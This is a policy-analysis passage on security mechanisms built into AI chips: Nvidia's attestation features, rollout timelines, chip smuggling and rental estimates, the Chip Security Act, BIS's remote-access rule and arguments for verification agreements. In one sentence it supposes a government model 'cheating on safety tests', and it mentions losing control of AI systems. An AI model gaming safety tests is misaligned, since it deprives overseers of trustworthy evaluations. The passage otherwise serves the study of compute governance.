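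Building security circuits into new chips offers the best protection because an attacker can't easily tamper with signals that never leave the chip. The factory also makes these circuits as part of the chip, so a smuggler can't intercept chips before someone adds a separate security device. But the chip designer has to do much of the work, the process takes years, and it doesn't help existing chips.

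### What each Nvidia generation has

Which upgrades are possible depends on the security hardware built into a chip at the factory. The table adds up Epoch AI's sales estimates for Nvidia's main data-centre chips up to 26 October 2025. Epoch AI infers these estimates from revenue and analysts' reports, and they leave out Ampere chips sold before 2022. The table compares chips in H100-equivalents, the number of 8-bit operations they perform per second relative to one H100.

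| Generation | Main chips | Chips sold | H100-equivalents | Security hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100, A800 | 1.0 million | 0.3 million | Checks signed firmware; lacks the H100's confidential mode |
| Hopper | H100, H200, H800, H20 | 5.9 million | 4.6 million | Fused key, signed reports and confidential mode |
| Blackwell | B200, B300 | 2.5 million | 6.4 million | Hopper's features plus encrypted NVLink |

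Hopper and Blackwell chips provide about 97% of this computing capacity, so most of it already comes from chips that can sign an attestation report. Ampere chips make up a tenth of the total by number but only 3% by capacity. A regulator that wasn't worried about small models could therefore leave Ampere chips out of a location scheme without losing much coverage.

Licensing is less certain, because outsiders still don't know how many spare fuses an H100 has for recording used licences.

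A scheme built on Nvidia's features would also miss other designers' chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounts for just over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. Google and Amazon run most of their chips themselves, so a US regulator could monitor those chips by questioning the two companies and inspecting their data centres, without needing a feature in every chip.

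### Why new silicon takes years

A chip's designers first decide what its parts will do and describe the circuits in a specialised programming language. They then simulate the design for a long time to find mistakes, because nobody can correct the wiring of a finished chip. Next they arrange billions of transistors and send the layout to a factory. The factory makes masks, the patterns through which light prints the circuits, and processes the first wafers over several months. If the test chips have a fault, the designers may have to change the masks and wait again. Server makers also need time to build and test machines around the new chip.

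Nvidia doesn't publish its development schedule, but Petrie and Aarne cite sources estimating that a major change takes about three years from design to release. Chip makers work on several generations at once, so a new requirement can arrive too late for a chip whose design is almost finished. A small, separate security block should be quicker to add than a new architecture, which helps explain why the estimates start at about a year.

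The table compares the two published timelines mentioned earlier. CNAS considers the spread of the mechanisms complete when enough chips have them, while Petrie and Aarne consider it complete when the older chips are no longer useful for frontier development.

| Estimate | Development | Spread | Total | If work starts in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years | Mid-2032 to the start of 2035 |
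| Petrie and Aarne | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years | Late 2030 to late 2034 |

Both clocks start when chip makers begin work, so neither total includes the time needed to pass a law or negotiate an agreement.

The second stage depends on how fast companies buy new chips. Petrie and Aarne took their figure from an Epoch AI analysis of Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI found that the total computing capacity of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and that a chip generation tends to fall below half of the total about four years after its introduction. Faster growth would shorten that time.

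One design could cover several companies' chips if the mechanism were built into their memory. All leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is hard to make, and Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add small processors to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that such processors could take snapshots of a chip's work and recheck some of its calculations. This would still take years, and it would not cover memory from manufacturers outside the scheme.

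Ansari points out that these timelines are about as long as a few companies will keep dominating chip manufacturing. A mechanism that arrives in 2033 may reach only some of the world's advanced chips if China has a large industry of its own by then.

### Smuggled and rented chips

In *Diversion and resale*, Epoch AI (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That estimate is about a third of the computing capacity inside the country, and as much as the American developer xAI had at the time.

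To reach this figure, Epoch AI first counted alleged diversions from official sales channels, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, the data centres of the Singaporean company Megaspeed appeared to hold about 50,000 fewer chips than it had imported. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI then allowed for undetected cases, which it put at about three-quarters of the total, and arrived at 530,000.

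Its second estimate, about 700,000, started from the number of dealers selling banned chips in China and how many each one sold. The two methods share some evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Epoch AI's figure for 2024, 169,000 chips, is close to the median of about 140,000 in an earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), but Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips.

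Epoch AI estimates that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, so many smuggled chips have the best attestation hardware Nvidia sells. But their owners won't run the attestation check. A register of sales would help more than another chip feature, because officials could then see which chips had failed to report.

Chinese companies also rent remote access to chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access supplies about 24% of China's AI computing capacity and smuggled Nvidia chips another 22% (Korea JoongAng Daily, *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*). Excluding rented chips, smuggled chips make up about 29% of the remaining capacity, close to Epoch AI's estimate of one third.

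The rental figure is less settled. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts remote access at about a fifth of China's capacity in November 2026. In April, before building a new model, the newsletter had estimated more than a third. It also estimates that rented chips make up a third of the capacity China could use for frontier training, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Domestic chips tend to be in smaller clusters, which are less useful for frontier training.

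A location check would not flag a rented chip, because the chip really is in Malaysia. To control rentals, a regulator would need to know who the customer was or what the chip was doing. The United States began restricting these rentals in November 2026.

Rented chips are much easier to reach than smuggled ones. According to ChinaTalk, three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Inspectors could visit all three in a day, and operators who want more Nvidia chips have a reason to cooperate.

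### Chinese designs and consumer cards

American rules can't put a mechanism into a chip that a Chinese company designs and makes in China. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to figures from the market-research firm IDC reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44%. Huawei had 28% of the market, Nvidia had 34%, and Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu and Hygon together had 19%.

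Counting chips overstates how much computing capacity would escape the mechanisms. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of the capacity of Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's Blackwell B200 has about two and a half times the H100's capacity. A buyer would therefore need more than three 910Cs to replace one B200. According to the Russian technology site ServerNews, Epoch AI also expects the combined capacity of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to be less than 4% of the capacity Nvidia ships worldwide. Nvidia told The Wire China that China has "millions of domestic chips, more than enough for every military use". That may be true, since military uses can need little capacity, but frontier training needs far more.

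Huawei's main obstacle is memory. The Chinese company CXMT has started to make HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If CXMT solves this problem, the number of chips outside any American scheme could grow quickly.

ServerNews also reports the Institute for Progress's forecast that China's AI capacity will grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, with US-designed chips supplying about 65%. The other 35%, about 3 million H100-equivalents, would come from chips that only the Chinese government could regulate. The institute made this forecast before the November restrictions, which could reduce the US-designed share.

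Under an international agreement, China could add mechanisms to its own chips. A guarantee processor in the network card or on a separate board would suit this case because it isn't tied to one company's chips. Both governments would still have to trust the device, and someone would have to fit it to chips already running.

Most proposals cover only data-centre chips, to avoid interfering with millions of gamers, so consumer graphics cards would escape them. The Wire China notes that US export controls have never applied to Nvidia's lower-end hardware. Consumer cards have much less memory than data-centre chips. Holding a model with a trillion two-byte weights would take 84 of Nvidia's RTX 4090s, which have 24 gigabytes each, compared with 25 H100s. The 4090 also lacks NVLink, so the cards would have to exchange data over slower connections.

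Consumer cards are a poor choice for frontier training but adequate for smaller models, as volunteers showed by training *Agora*'s 8.6-billion-weight model. Some factories convert gaming cards for data centres, which makes the boundary between consumer and data-centre chips less clear. A regulator might have to require the mechanism in the most powerful consumer cards too, or make those cards harder to convert.

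### A smaller share, but not fewer chips

New chips soon provide most of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. If that growth continued and every chip sold from today carried a new mechanism, today's chips would provide 30% of the total after one year (1 ÷ 3.3) and 9% after two years (1 ÷ 3.3²).

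| Growth per year | Old chips' share after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 37% | 14% | 5% |
| 3.3-fold | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 4.1-fold | 24% | 6% | 1.5% |

The growth rate comes from a trend fitted to quarterly sales. Growth was slightly slower in 2025, when the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, old chips would make up 11% of the stock after two years.

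Replacement is also slower than the table suggests, because companies keep selling the old model after the new one appears. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's first Blackwell sales were in the last quarter of 2024. A year later, the older Ampere and Hopper chips still provided 44% of the Nvidia capacity sold since 2022, and Nvidia was continuing to sell H100s and H200s. A government that wanted chips replaced as fast as the table shows would have to set a date after which Nvidia could no longer sell chips without the mechanism.

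Most old chips also keep working as their share falls. Epoch AI describes the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents as roughly 3% of the global total at the end of 2025, which implies a total of around 20 million. If 5% of those chips failed each year, about 17 million H100-equivalents would still work after three years. At the useful speed assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or about 0.15% of the 20 million.

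How much old chips without these mechanisms matter depends on what their users want. A developer trying to keep up with the frontier will soon need more capacity than old chips can provide. A group that wants a model as capable as today's could train one on old chips at any time before they wear out, and better training methods would gradually reduce the number of chips it needed. A safety rule based on a fixed FLOP threshold is therefore much easier to evade with old chips than an export control meant to preserve a lead.

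Delay increases the number of chips that escape, because every chip sold before the mechanism arrives is uncovered. If a new design took 18 months and growth continued at 3.3-fold a year, the 20 million H100-equivalents would become about 120 million by the time the first protected chip went on sale. Two years later, those chips would make up only 9% of the total but would still number 120 million. A four-year delay at the same growth rate would leave more than 2 billion uncovered, though Petrie and Aarne doubt that growth can continue at this pace past 2030, because the chips would need a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

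This is a good argument for putting modest features into chips early. An attestation key and a few hundred spare fuses take up almost no space, and a regulator could decide later whether to use them. If a chip is sold without them, the only substitute is added hardware, and the owner has to let someone install it.

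## What have laws and export licences required so far?

Chip makers gain little by adding a licence check their customers did not ask for, so a government has to require the feature or reward companies for building it. As of 3 December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring any such feature in AI chips. The Commerce Department had mostly placed conditions on buyers and shipments instead.

### An exemption as a reward

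The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls AI chips through two categories on its export list. Category 3A090 covers chips above certain performance levels, and 4A090 covers servers and other computers that contain them. Exporters need a licence to send either to China and many other countries. When BIS (2023) revised these controls in October 2023, it invited public comment until 18 December on questions including whether chips with suitable technical safeguards could be exempt.

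RAND's January 2024 report developed that idea. Chips with a mechanism approved by BIS could be sold without a licence. Normally, if a company in a restricted country wants 1,000 H100s to answer customers' questions, the seller applies for a licence, waits and may be refused. With an exemption, the seller could ship the chips at once in fixed sets that are of little use for a large training run. The seller would gain a market, the buyer would get chips sooner, and BIS would have one less application to review. Nvidia has responded to this kind of incentive before, when it designed the A800 and H800 to fit under the 2022 link-speed limit.

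But an exemption also removes the government's other protections. A buyer who defeats the link limit breaks no licence conditions, because there is no licence. BIS has not adopted the idea, and Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the department's latest rule left the technical definitions of both categories unchanged.

### Conditions on the buyer

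The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, required a licence to export advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions. It based access on how trustworthy the buyer was, rather than the chip. According to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies and countries willing to accept certain security measures would get access to the large clusters needed for training. Exporters had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration announced that month that it was dropping it. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and says it never enforced it.

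In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed officials to explore location verification for AI chips. CAIS Action Fund reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, confirmed that this work was under way. The plan imposed no duty on chip makers.

Licences for China came with conditions too. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200. The conditions include a cap on shipments of each chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. Buyers must also screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

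BIS can check the cap against sales records, but it relies on the Chinese buyer for the screening. Nvidia resisted even these conditions, according to Semafor reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). Its general counsel reportedly said that having to identify cloud customers before shipping would be a deal-killer, and the company wanted vetting to start at tens of thousands of chips rather than a few thousand. The conditions have barely been tested in practice, since none of the roughly 880,000 chips approved for Chinese buyers had shipped as of May 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

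### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced a House version on 15 May, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026.

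The revised bill defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware and physical checks, so it does not require a new feature in the silicon. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three kinds of proof that would be acceptable:

- inspections of the data centre
- attestations by the company, meaning statements from its staff rather than the signed reports that a chip produces
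- signals from the chip itself, known as pings.

The case of the Malaysian smuggler described earlier shows how much the choice of verification method matters. An announced inspection would have found all 2,400 chips in place, and a shell company would have signed any statement. Once the chips left, daily pings would have stopped or started arriving too late. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which gives a cheater time to prepare.

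Commerce would decide which mechanisms to require. The first would have to use techniques that were feasible when the Act became law, so the department could not wait for a new generation of chips. It would then study stronger mechanisms and could require them later. Rehman compares the bill's deadlines with those in the 2025 version. The last column assumes that the Act becomes law in December 2026.

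| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year | December 2027 |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the study | December 2030 |

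Commerce could act before these deadlines. If it took all the time allowed and then asked for new circuits, most of the computing capacity in use would not have them until well into the 2030s.

The duty applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It would therefore not cover a chip that arrived in Malaysia in 2024 and stays with the same owner, or one already smuggled into China.

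The reporting rule covers chips that don't respond, a case that attestation alone leaves unresolved. Companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. They would also have to report evidence of tampering. BIS could interpret these reports much more easily with a register of every exported chip and its user, but the bill permits, and does not require, Commerce to keep one.

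The Act would not let anyone switch off a chip, as the Argentine news site Infobae points out. If a ping showed that an H100 had moved to Shenzhen, the chip would keep working. US officials could investigate the exporter, prosecute the people involved and deny them further chips.

The bill had not become law by 3 December 2026. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were circulating revised text for the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, and that the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to it. That day, Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) quoted the head of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, who put the chance of at least a couple of the pending chip measures passing as high as 65%. This is an advocate's guess about several bills together, so it is weak evidence of this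 bill's chances.

### Can chip makers comply?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. According to Semafor's sources, as relayed by Freedom Bunker, Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that it could not meet a requirement to locate its chips. Nvidia reportedly said that doing so would take entirely new technology and that owners could easily fake the results.

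Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who worked with Nvidia on the technical questions, gave MIT Technology Review a different account. He said the company's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. The two accounts may describe different people, dates or versions of the requirement, and neither is documented.

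The technical evidence supports Foster's view that a basic check is possible. Chips that can sign a reply to a nonce are already on sale, and Reuters reported in 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google tracks the location of the AI chips in its own data centres. But Google controls those buildings, while the bill is aimed at owners who might lie. The risk of faked results is therefore a stronger objection than infeasibility, especially as researchers have extracted attestation keys from the processors that Nvidia's confidential mode relies on.

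*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the options for tracking chips. It judged each method on whether someone could verify the result, how accurate and secure it was, and whether it could be repeated. Pings and physical inspections ranked above video inspections, inventory software and having owners post chips in for examination. Pings were also more cost-effective than physical inspections and would scale better, probably mainly because a ping system needs servers and software whether it checks a thousand chips or a million, while inspectors have to travel to every site.

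CSET still recommends inspections to follow up suspicious results, which could take substantial work. If one chip in 20 failed each year, the rate used earlier for sealed enclosures, about 50,000 of every million exported chips would stop responding each year, or nearly 1,000 a week, not counting smuggled chips. CSET calls the cost of a location system feasible but not trivial. It expects the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to its weaknesses.

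CSET would let companies choose their own method at first, as the bill allows, and then have BIS require the best one after a trial. It would also make one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. A third party certified by BIS would run the servers, because a chip maker that checks its own customers has a conflict of interest.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

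Nvidia already runs a location tool, Fleet Intelligence, which was optional when it launched in December 2025. It reports readings such as power draw and how busy each chip is. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that it could also identify the country a chip was in, but did not say whether the tool would help against smuggling. When MIT Technology Review asked about tracking in October 2026, Nvidia replied that officials and the press had found only insignificant diversion of controlled products.

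On 30 November, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some foreign cloud companies specialising in AI, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Its chief executive was due to answer questions in Congress the next day. Nvidia did not name the companies, but Moran (2026), in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs*, suggests that Australia's IREN and the Dutch company Nebius could be among them. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

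The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 1% of the 9.5 million data-centre chips that Nvidia sold between the start of 2022 and October 2025. The new requirement should raise that share, and it targets companies like Megaspeed. Investigators found that Megaspeed's data centres appeared to hold about 50,000 fewer chips than the company had imported. If all the imported chips had been required to report, and Nvidia had compared the reports with its sales, the gap would have been obvious much sooner.

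The requirement has two weaknesses that a law could fix. Nvidia can change it at any time, and the company that decides whether a customer's explanation is good enough also wants to sell that customer more chips. A third weakness would remain under the Chip Security Act, because even a perfect location report does not show who is using the chip over the internet.

### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department addressed remote use directly in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule, aimed mainly at China, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the data centre will supply a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

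A large amount means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000, and 750 H100s reach the threshold. At the useful speed assumed earlier, they would need just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The rule therefore applies well below the scale of frontier training.

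In principle, the rule covers training distributed across data centres, because BIS adds together the capacity of "linked" sites, meaning those connected so that they work as a single pool. A Chinese developer renting just under 750 H100s per site would need about 39 sites to reach the 29,000 required for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and using all 39 for one run would link them. Enforcement still depends on someone noticing that the sites are working together.

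The duty continues after the chips are installed. If a data centre in Thailand starts renting that much capacity to a Chinese company in 2028, its owner or operator will need a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that exporters who ship without a licence must warn recipients about the licence requirement and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, Holland & Knight explains, the law presumes that the exporter knew about the restricted use. Exporters also have to consider customers elsewhere who train models for a Chinese company.

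Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, is exempt if the parties file a report. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover systems that incorporate generative models. BIS currently relies on the report, but evidence from chips could eventually help, since a detector trained on declared work might flag a supposed recommender system that was doing something else.

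A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a US-based company or owned by one and meets certain reporting requirements. Holland & Knight says a similar requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved buyers. According to Greenberg Traurig, BIS will judge applications for the first five countries partly on how well each country enforces export controls. On 23 November the department also added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies.

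The main provisions that BIS and the law firms describe rely on licences, notices, customer checks and reports, not on technical safeguards in the chip. This is workable partly because the threshold uses TPP, which measures what a group of chips could do at full speed. An inspector can calculate it from a list of the chips, without a meter on each one. It is harder to establish who ultimately controls the customer, which data from a chip can't show.

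Congress may also have to give the rule a firmer legal basis. The Remote Access Security Act would authorize the Commerce Department to regulate the renting of computing power, according to The Standard, and Nvidia says it supports legislation of this kind.

### Foster's licence to run

Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would propose a law in 2027 that goes beyond location checks and requires advanced processors to have a licence to operate. Infobae reports that each chip would have to verify its licence before going online. Foster had already proposed a start-up lock in May 2025, but the Chip Security Act did not include it.

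Under Foster's plan, a chip found in Shenzhen could lose its licence as well as expose its exporter. How soon the chip stopped working would depend on how long the licence lasted and whether the chip checked it again after starting up. Commerce could not use the Chip Security Act to impose such a lock, because of the clause that rules out reading the Act as requiring a kill switch. Foster's outline does not specify who would sign the licences or whether the duty would apply to chips already sold. Owners of those chips would have little reason to install the necessary firmware.

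Foster's party will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, which should help his proposal reach a vote. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if every member votes, so the proposal would need either President Trump's signature or a good number of Republican votes.

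## What are the strategic arguments for and against?

The US government has so far relied mainly on licences, customer checks and company reports. Supporters of hardware-enabled mechanisms argue that these will not be enough if chips spread more widely or if rival governments agree to limit AI. Some objections come from people who doubt that any method can control chips for long, and others come from the supporters' own caveats.

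### Agreements between rivals

To check that a rival has kept to a limit on AI training, a government would want to see the code, data and weights, which the rival most wants to keep secret. Aarne and Petrie think guarantee processors could ease this conflict by signing a short statement, such as that a training run used less than 10^26 FLOP, and releasing nothing else. This could work even for a military data centre with no outside connection.

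One suggestion is that verification could start informally. If developers can prove that they test their models for dangerous abilities, their rivals will feel less pressure to skip their own tests. Signed records could also make warnings believable. If a government discovered that one of its models had been cheating on safety tests, rivals might dismiss its warning as a trick to slow them down, but a signed record of the tests would be harder to dismiss.

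Both sides also need a reason to keep an agreement. Aarne and Petrie model two blocs that can either keep an agreement or race for dominance and risk a catastrophe that harms both, such as a war or losing control of an AI system. In their model, a perceived 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both blocs in the agreement, provided that neither values winning at much more than 1.5 times the present balance of power and that the first to defect has at most a 75% chance of winning.

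A simplified version of the sum gives nearly the same answer. Count the present balance as 1, a win as 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe as 0. Without a catastrophe, a bloc that defects first can expect 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, which is better than the 1 it already has. An 11% risk of catastrophe cancels the gain, because 1.125 × 0.89 is about 1. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Value of winning (present balance = 1) | First defector's chance of winning | Risk of catastrophe that removes the temptation |
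|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | None needed |
| 1.5 | 75% | 11% |
| 1.5 | 90% | 26% |
| 3 | 75% | 56% |

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verifies compliance would probably be more stable than one that enforces rules on the chip, partly because a government would gain less by cheating first. If the chips have no locks, the other side can start racing as soon as it detects cheating. If the chips enforce the rules, a government that has secretly found a way round them could pull ahead while its rival was still trying to unlock its own chips. Enforcement would be more stable if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, which Aarne and Petrie don't find plausible at present.

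The value of winning is the assumption most open to dispute. A government that expects AI to bring lasting dominance might put it far above 1.5, and a bloc that is already ahead gives up more by agreeing. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the leader could share its models or let the other bloc veto new training runs, but they accept that this would be a large sacrifice for the leader.

### Wider exports and an option to halt

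Chip features might also let the United States loosen its export controls. Aarne and Petrie expect many buyers in restricted countries to want a way to prove they are keeping to their licence conditions. CNAS adds that without export controls, governments might need intrusive surveillance to prevent malicious uses of AI, and that chip features could offer a better trade-off.

In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, published by the Institute for Progress, Ammann and Dalrymple propose exporting chips together with AI models that run only on chips with working safeguards. A buyer could use a powerful model but not copy it or remove its protections. They compare AI to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers had to guess how far a car had travelled. The comparison also shows a weakness in the proposal, because sellers learned to wind odometers back, a practice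 Congress banned in 1972.

Ammann and Dalrymple doubt that chip makers will build the technology in time, since no company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives. They propose a three-year open research programme with public backing, costing about $30 million. It would end with a prototype that works in realistic conditions, which industry would then develop into products.

Another argument for starting early is that governments might one day want to stop large training runs altogether. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call the technical, legal and institutional means of doing so an "Off Switch". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and believe that AI development will probably end in catastrophe if it continues as it is. But they think even people who disagree should want governments to be able to stop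 it. Chip features take years to spread, so a government that waited for an emergency would have to rely on the chips already in use.

An off switch creates risks even if nobody uses it, because someone has to control it. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of losing control of AI, misuse and war as low under their plan, but the risk of "bad lock-in", such as a lasting authoritarian regime, as medium.

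### Buyers who leave and models that need fewer chips

Foreign buyers may prefer chips that the US government cannot monitor or stop. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese developers have begun running strong open models on Huawei and Cambricon chips, and training some models on domestic chips. It also finds that Chinese chip production has grown faster as US export controls have tightened. However, this evidence is about limits on sales rather than safeguards built into chips, and Beijing might have funded much of the growth even without the controls.

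How buyers respond to safeguards would depend on their alternatives. A Saudi company that needs a licence to buy H100s might gladly accept a location check in return for quicker approval. A German company that can already buy them freely would get only the drawbacks. The risk of losing customers is therefore a stronger argument against a worldwide requirement than against safeguards offered in exchange for access. Limiting the requirement to data-centre chips would also reduce that risk. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a draft US bill on chip security excluded consumer hardware.

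Better training methods could weaken controls even if no buyer switched suppliers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that algorithmic advances have already undermined the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* says DeepSeek's success with limited computing power encouraged proponents of this argument.

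Aarne and Petrie reply that the same advances usually help developers with more chips, who therefore stay ahead. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 29,000 H100s for 100 days today would take about 9,700 a year from now and 1,100 after three years, but a developer that still had 29,000 chips could train something much better. The leaders could use their stronger models to defend against the weaker ones. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about this defence because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to attack with than to defend against.

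If Aarne and Petrie are right, governments need to control only the most advanced models at any given time, but if Barnett and Scher are right, some abilities will stay dangerous even as the most advanced models improve, so the compute limit has to keep falling. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that an expert panel lower the limit whenever models reach the same test scores with less computation. Each reduction would bring more chips and owners under the rule.

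### Concentrated power and false confidence

A mechanism in most of the world's AI chips would give whoever controlled it influence over much of the world's AI. Aarne and Petrie distinguish rules that bind every user equally from powers to restrict particular users, which are easier to abuse. They argue that verification alone adds little to a government's power, because owners always know what they are proving and can refuse. But verification works only if refusing has consequences, so an owner facing sanctions may have little choice.

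Sharing control could also spread power more evenly. If every rule change needed the consent of several states, countries that had fallen behind in AI would keep a say in how others used it. But a state that found a flaw affecting many chips could exploit it and then refuse to sign the update that fixed it. Aarne and Petrie think even this possibility could make enforced rules unacceptable to major states.

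Governments might also trust the chips too much and cut back on inspections. Aarne and Petrie say that a system could do without a register of chips only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof, blocked every violation, and faced no threat from chips without the mechanism. They don't expect these conditions to hold when governments first rely on the technology. But they suggest that a mature system might leave most AI chips largely untracked and uninspected, which would tempt governments trying to save money.

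Koopmanschap and Barten found a similar imbalance in the eight proposed agreements they compared, which paid more attention to chips already under supervision than to stopping unsupervised purchases or finding hidden sites. Inspectors who cannot find hidden sites will see only the chips that owners choose to show them.

### What other methods can do

Governments could pursue the same goals with methods that don't require anything in the chip.

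| Method | What it does well | What it misses | What a chip feature could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports by cloud providers | Show who rents chips, and how many | Owners who use their own chips; false reports | Signed records that a provider can't easily alter |
| Inspections | Count chips and look for tampering, starting now | Work between visits; sites that inspectors can't enter | Evidence between visits |
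| Monitoring at the edge of a data centre | Records traffic without trusting the chips | Hidden connections; secret work that produces only a short answer | A check on work inside the cluster |
| Export enforcement | Blocks sales and punishes smugglers | Chips that have already reached a banned buyer | A warning that a chip has moved, or a licence that runs out |

Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, repeated calculations and chip features could together control a known site. Inspectors could have the power cut off if doubts remained, so chip features matter less for making control possible at such a site than for making it cheaper and letting permitted work continue. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these benefits to make governments more willing to accept controls.

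Hardware-enabled mechanisms are most useful after a chip leaves a supervised site, because its licence can still run out when inspectors can no longer find it. Aarne and Petrie apply this to a government that falsely claims to have lost chips it has moved to a secret data centre. If everyone could verify that those chips would receive no more licences, rivals would not have to decide whether to believe the claim.

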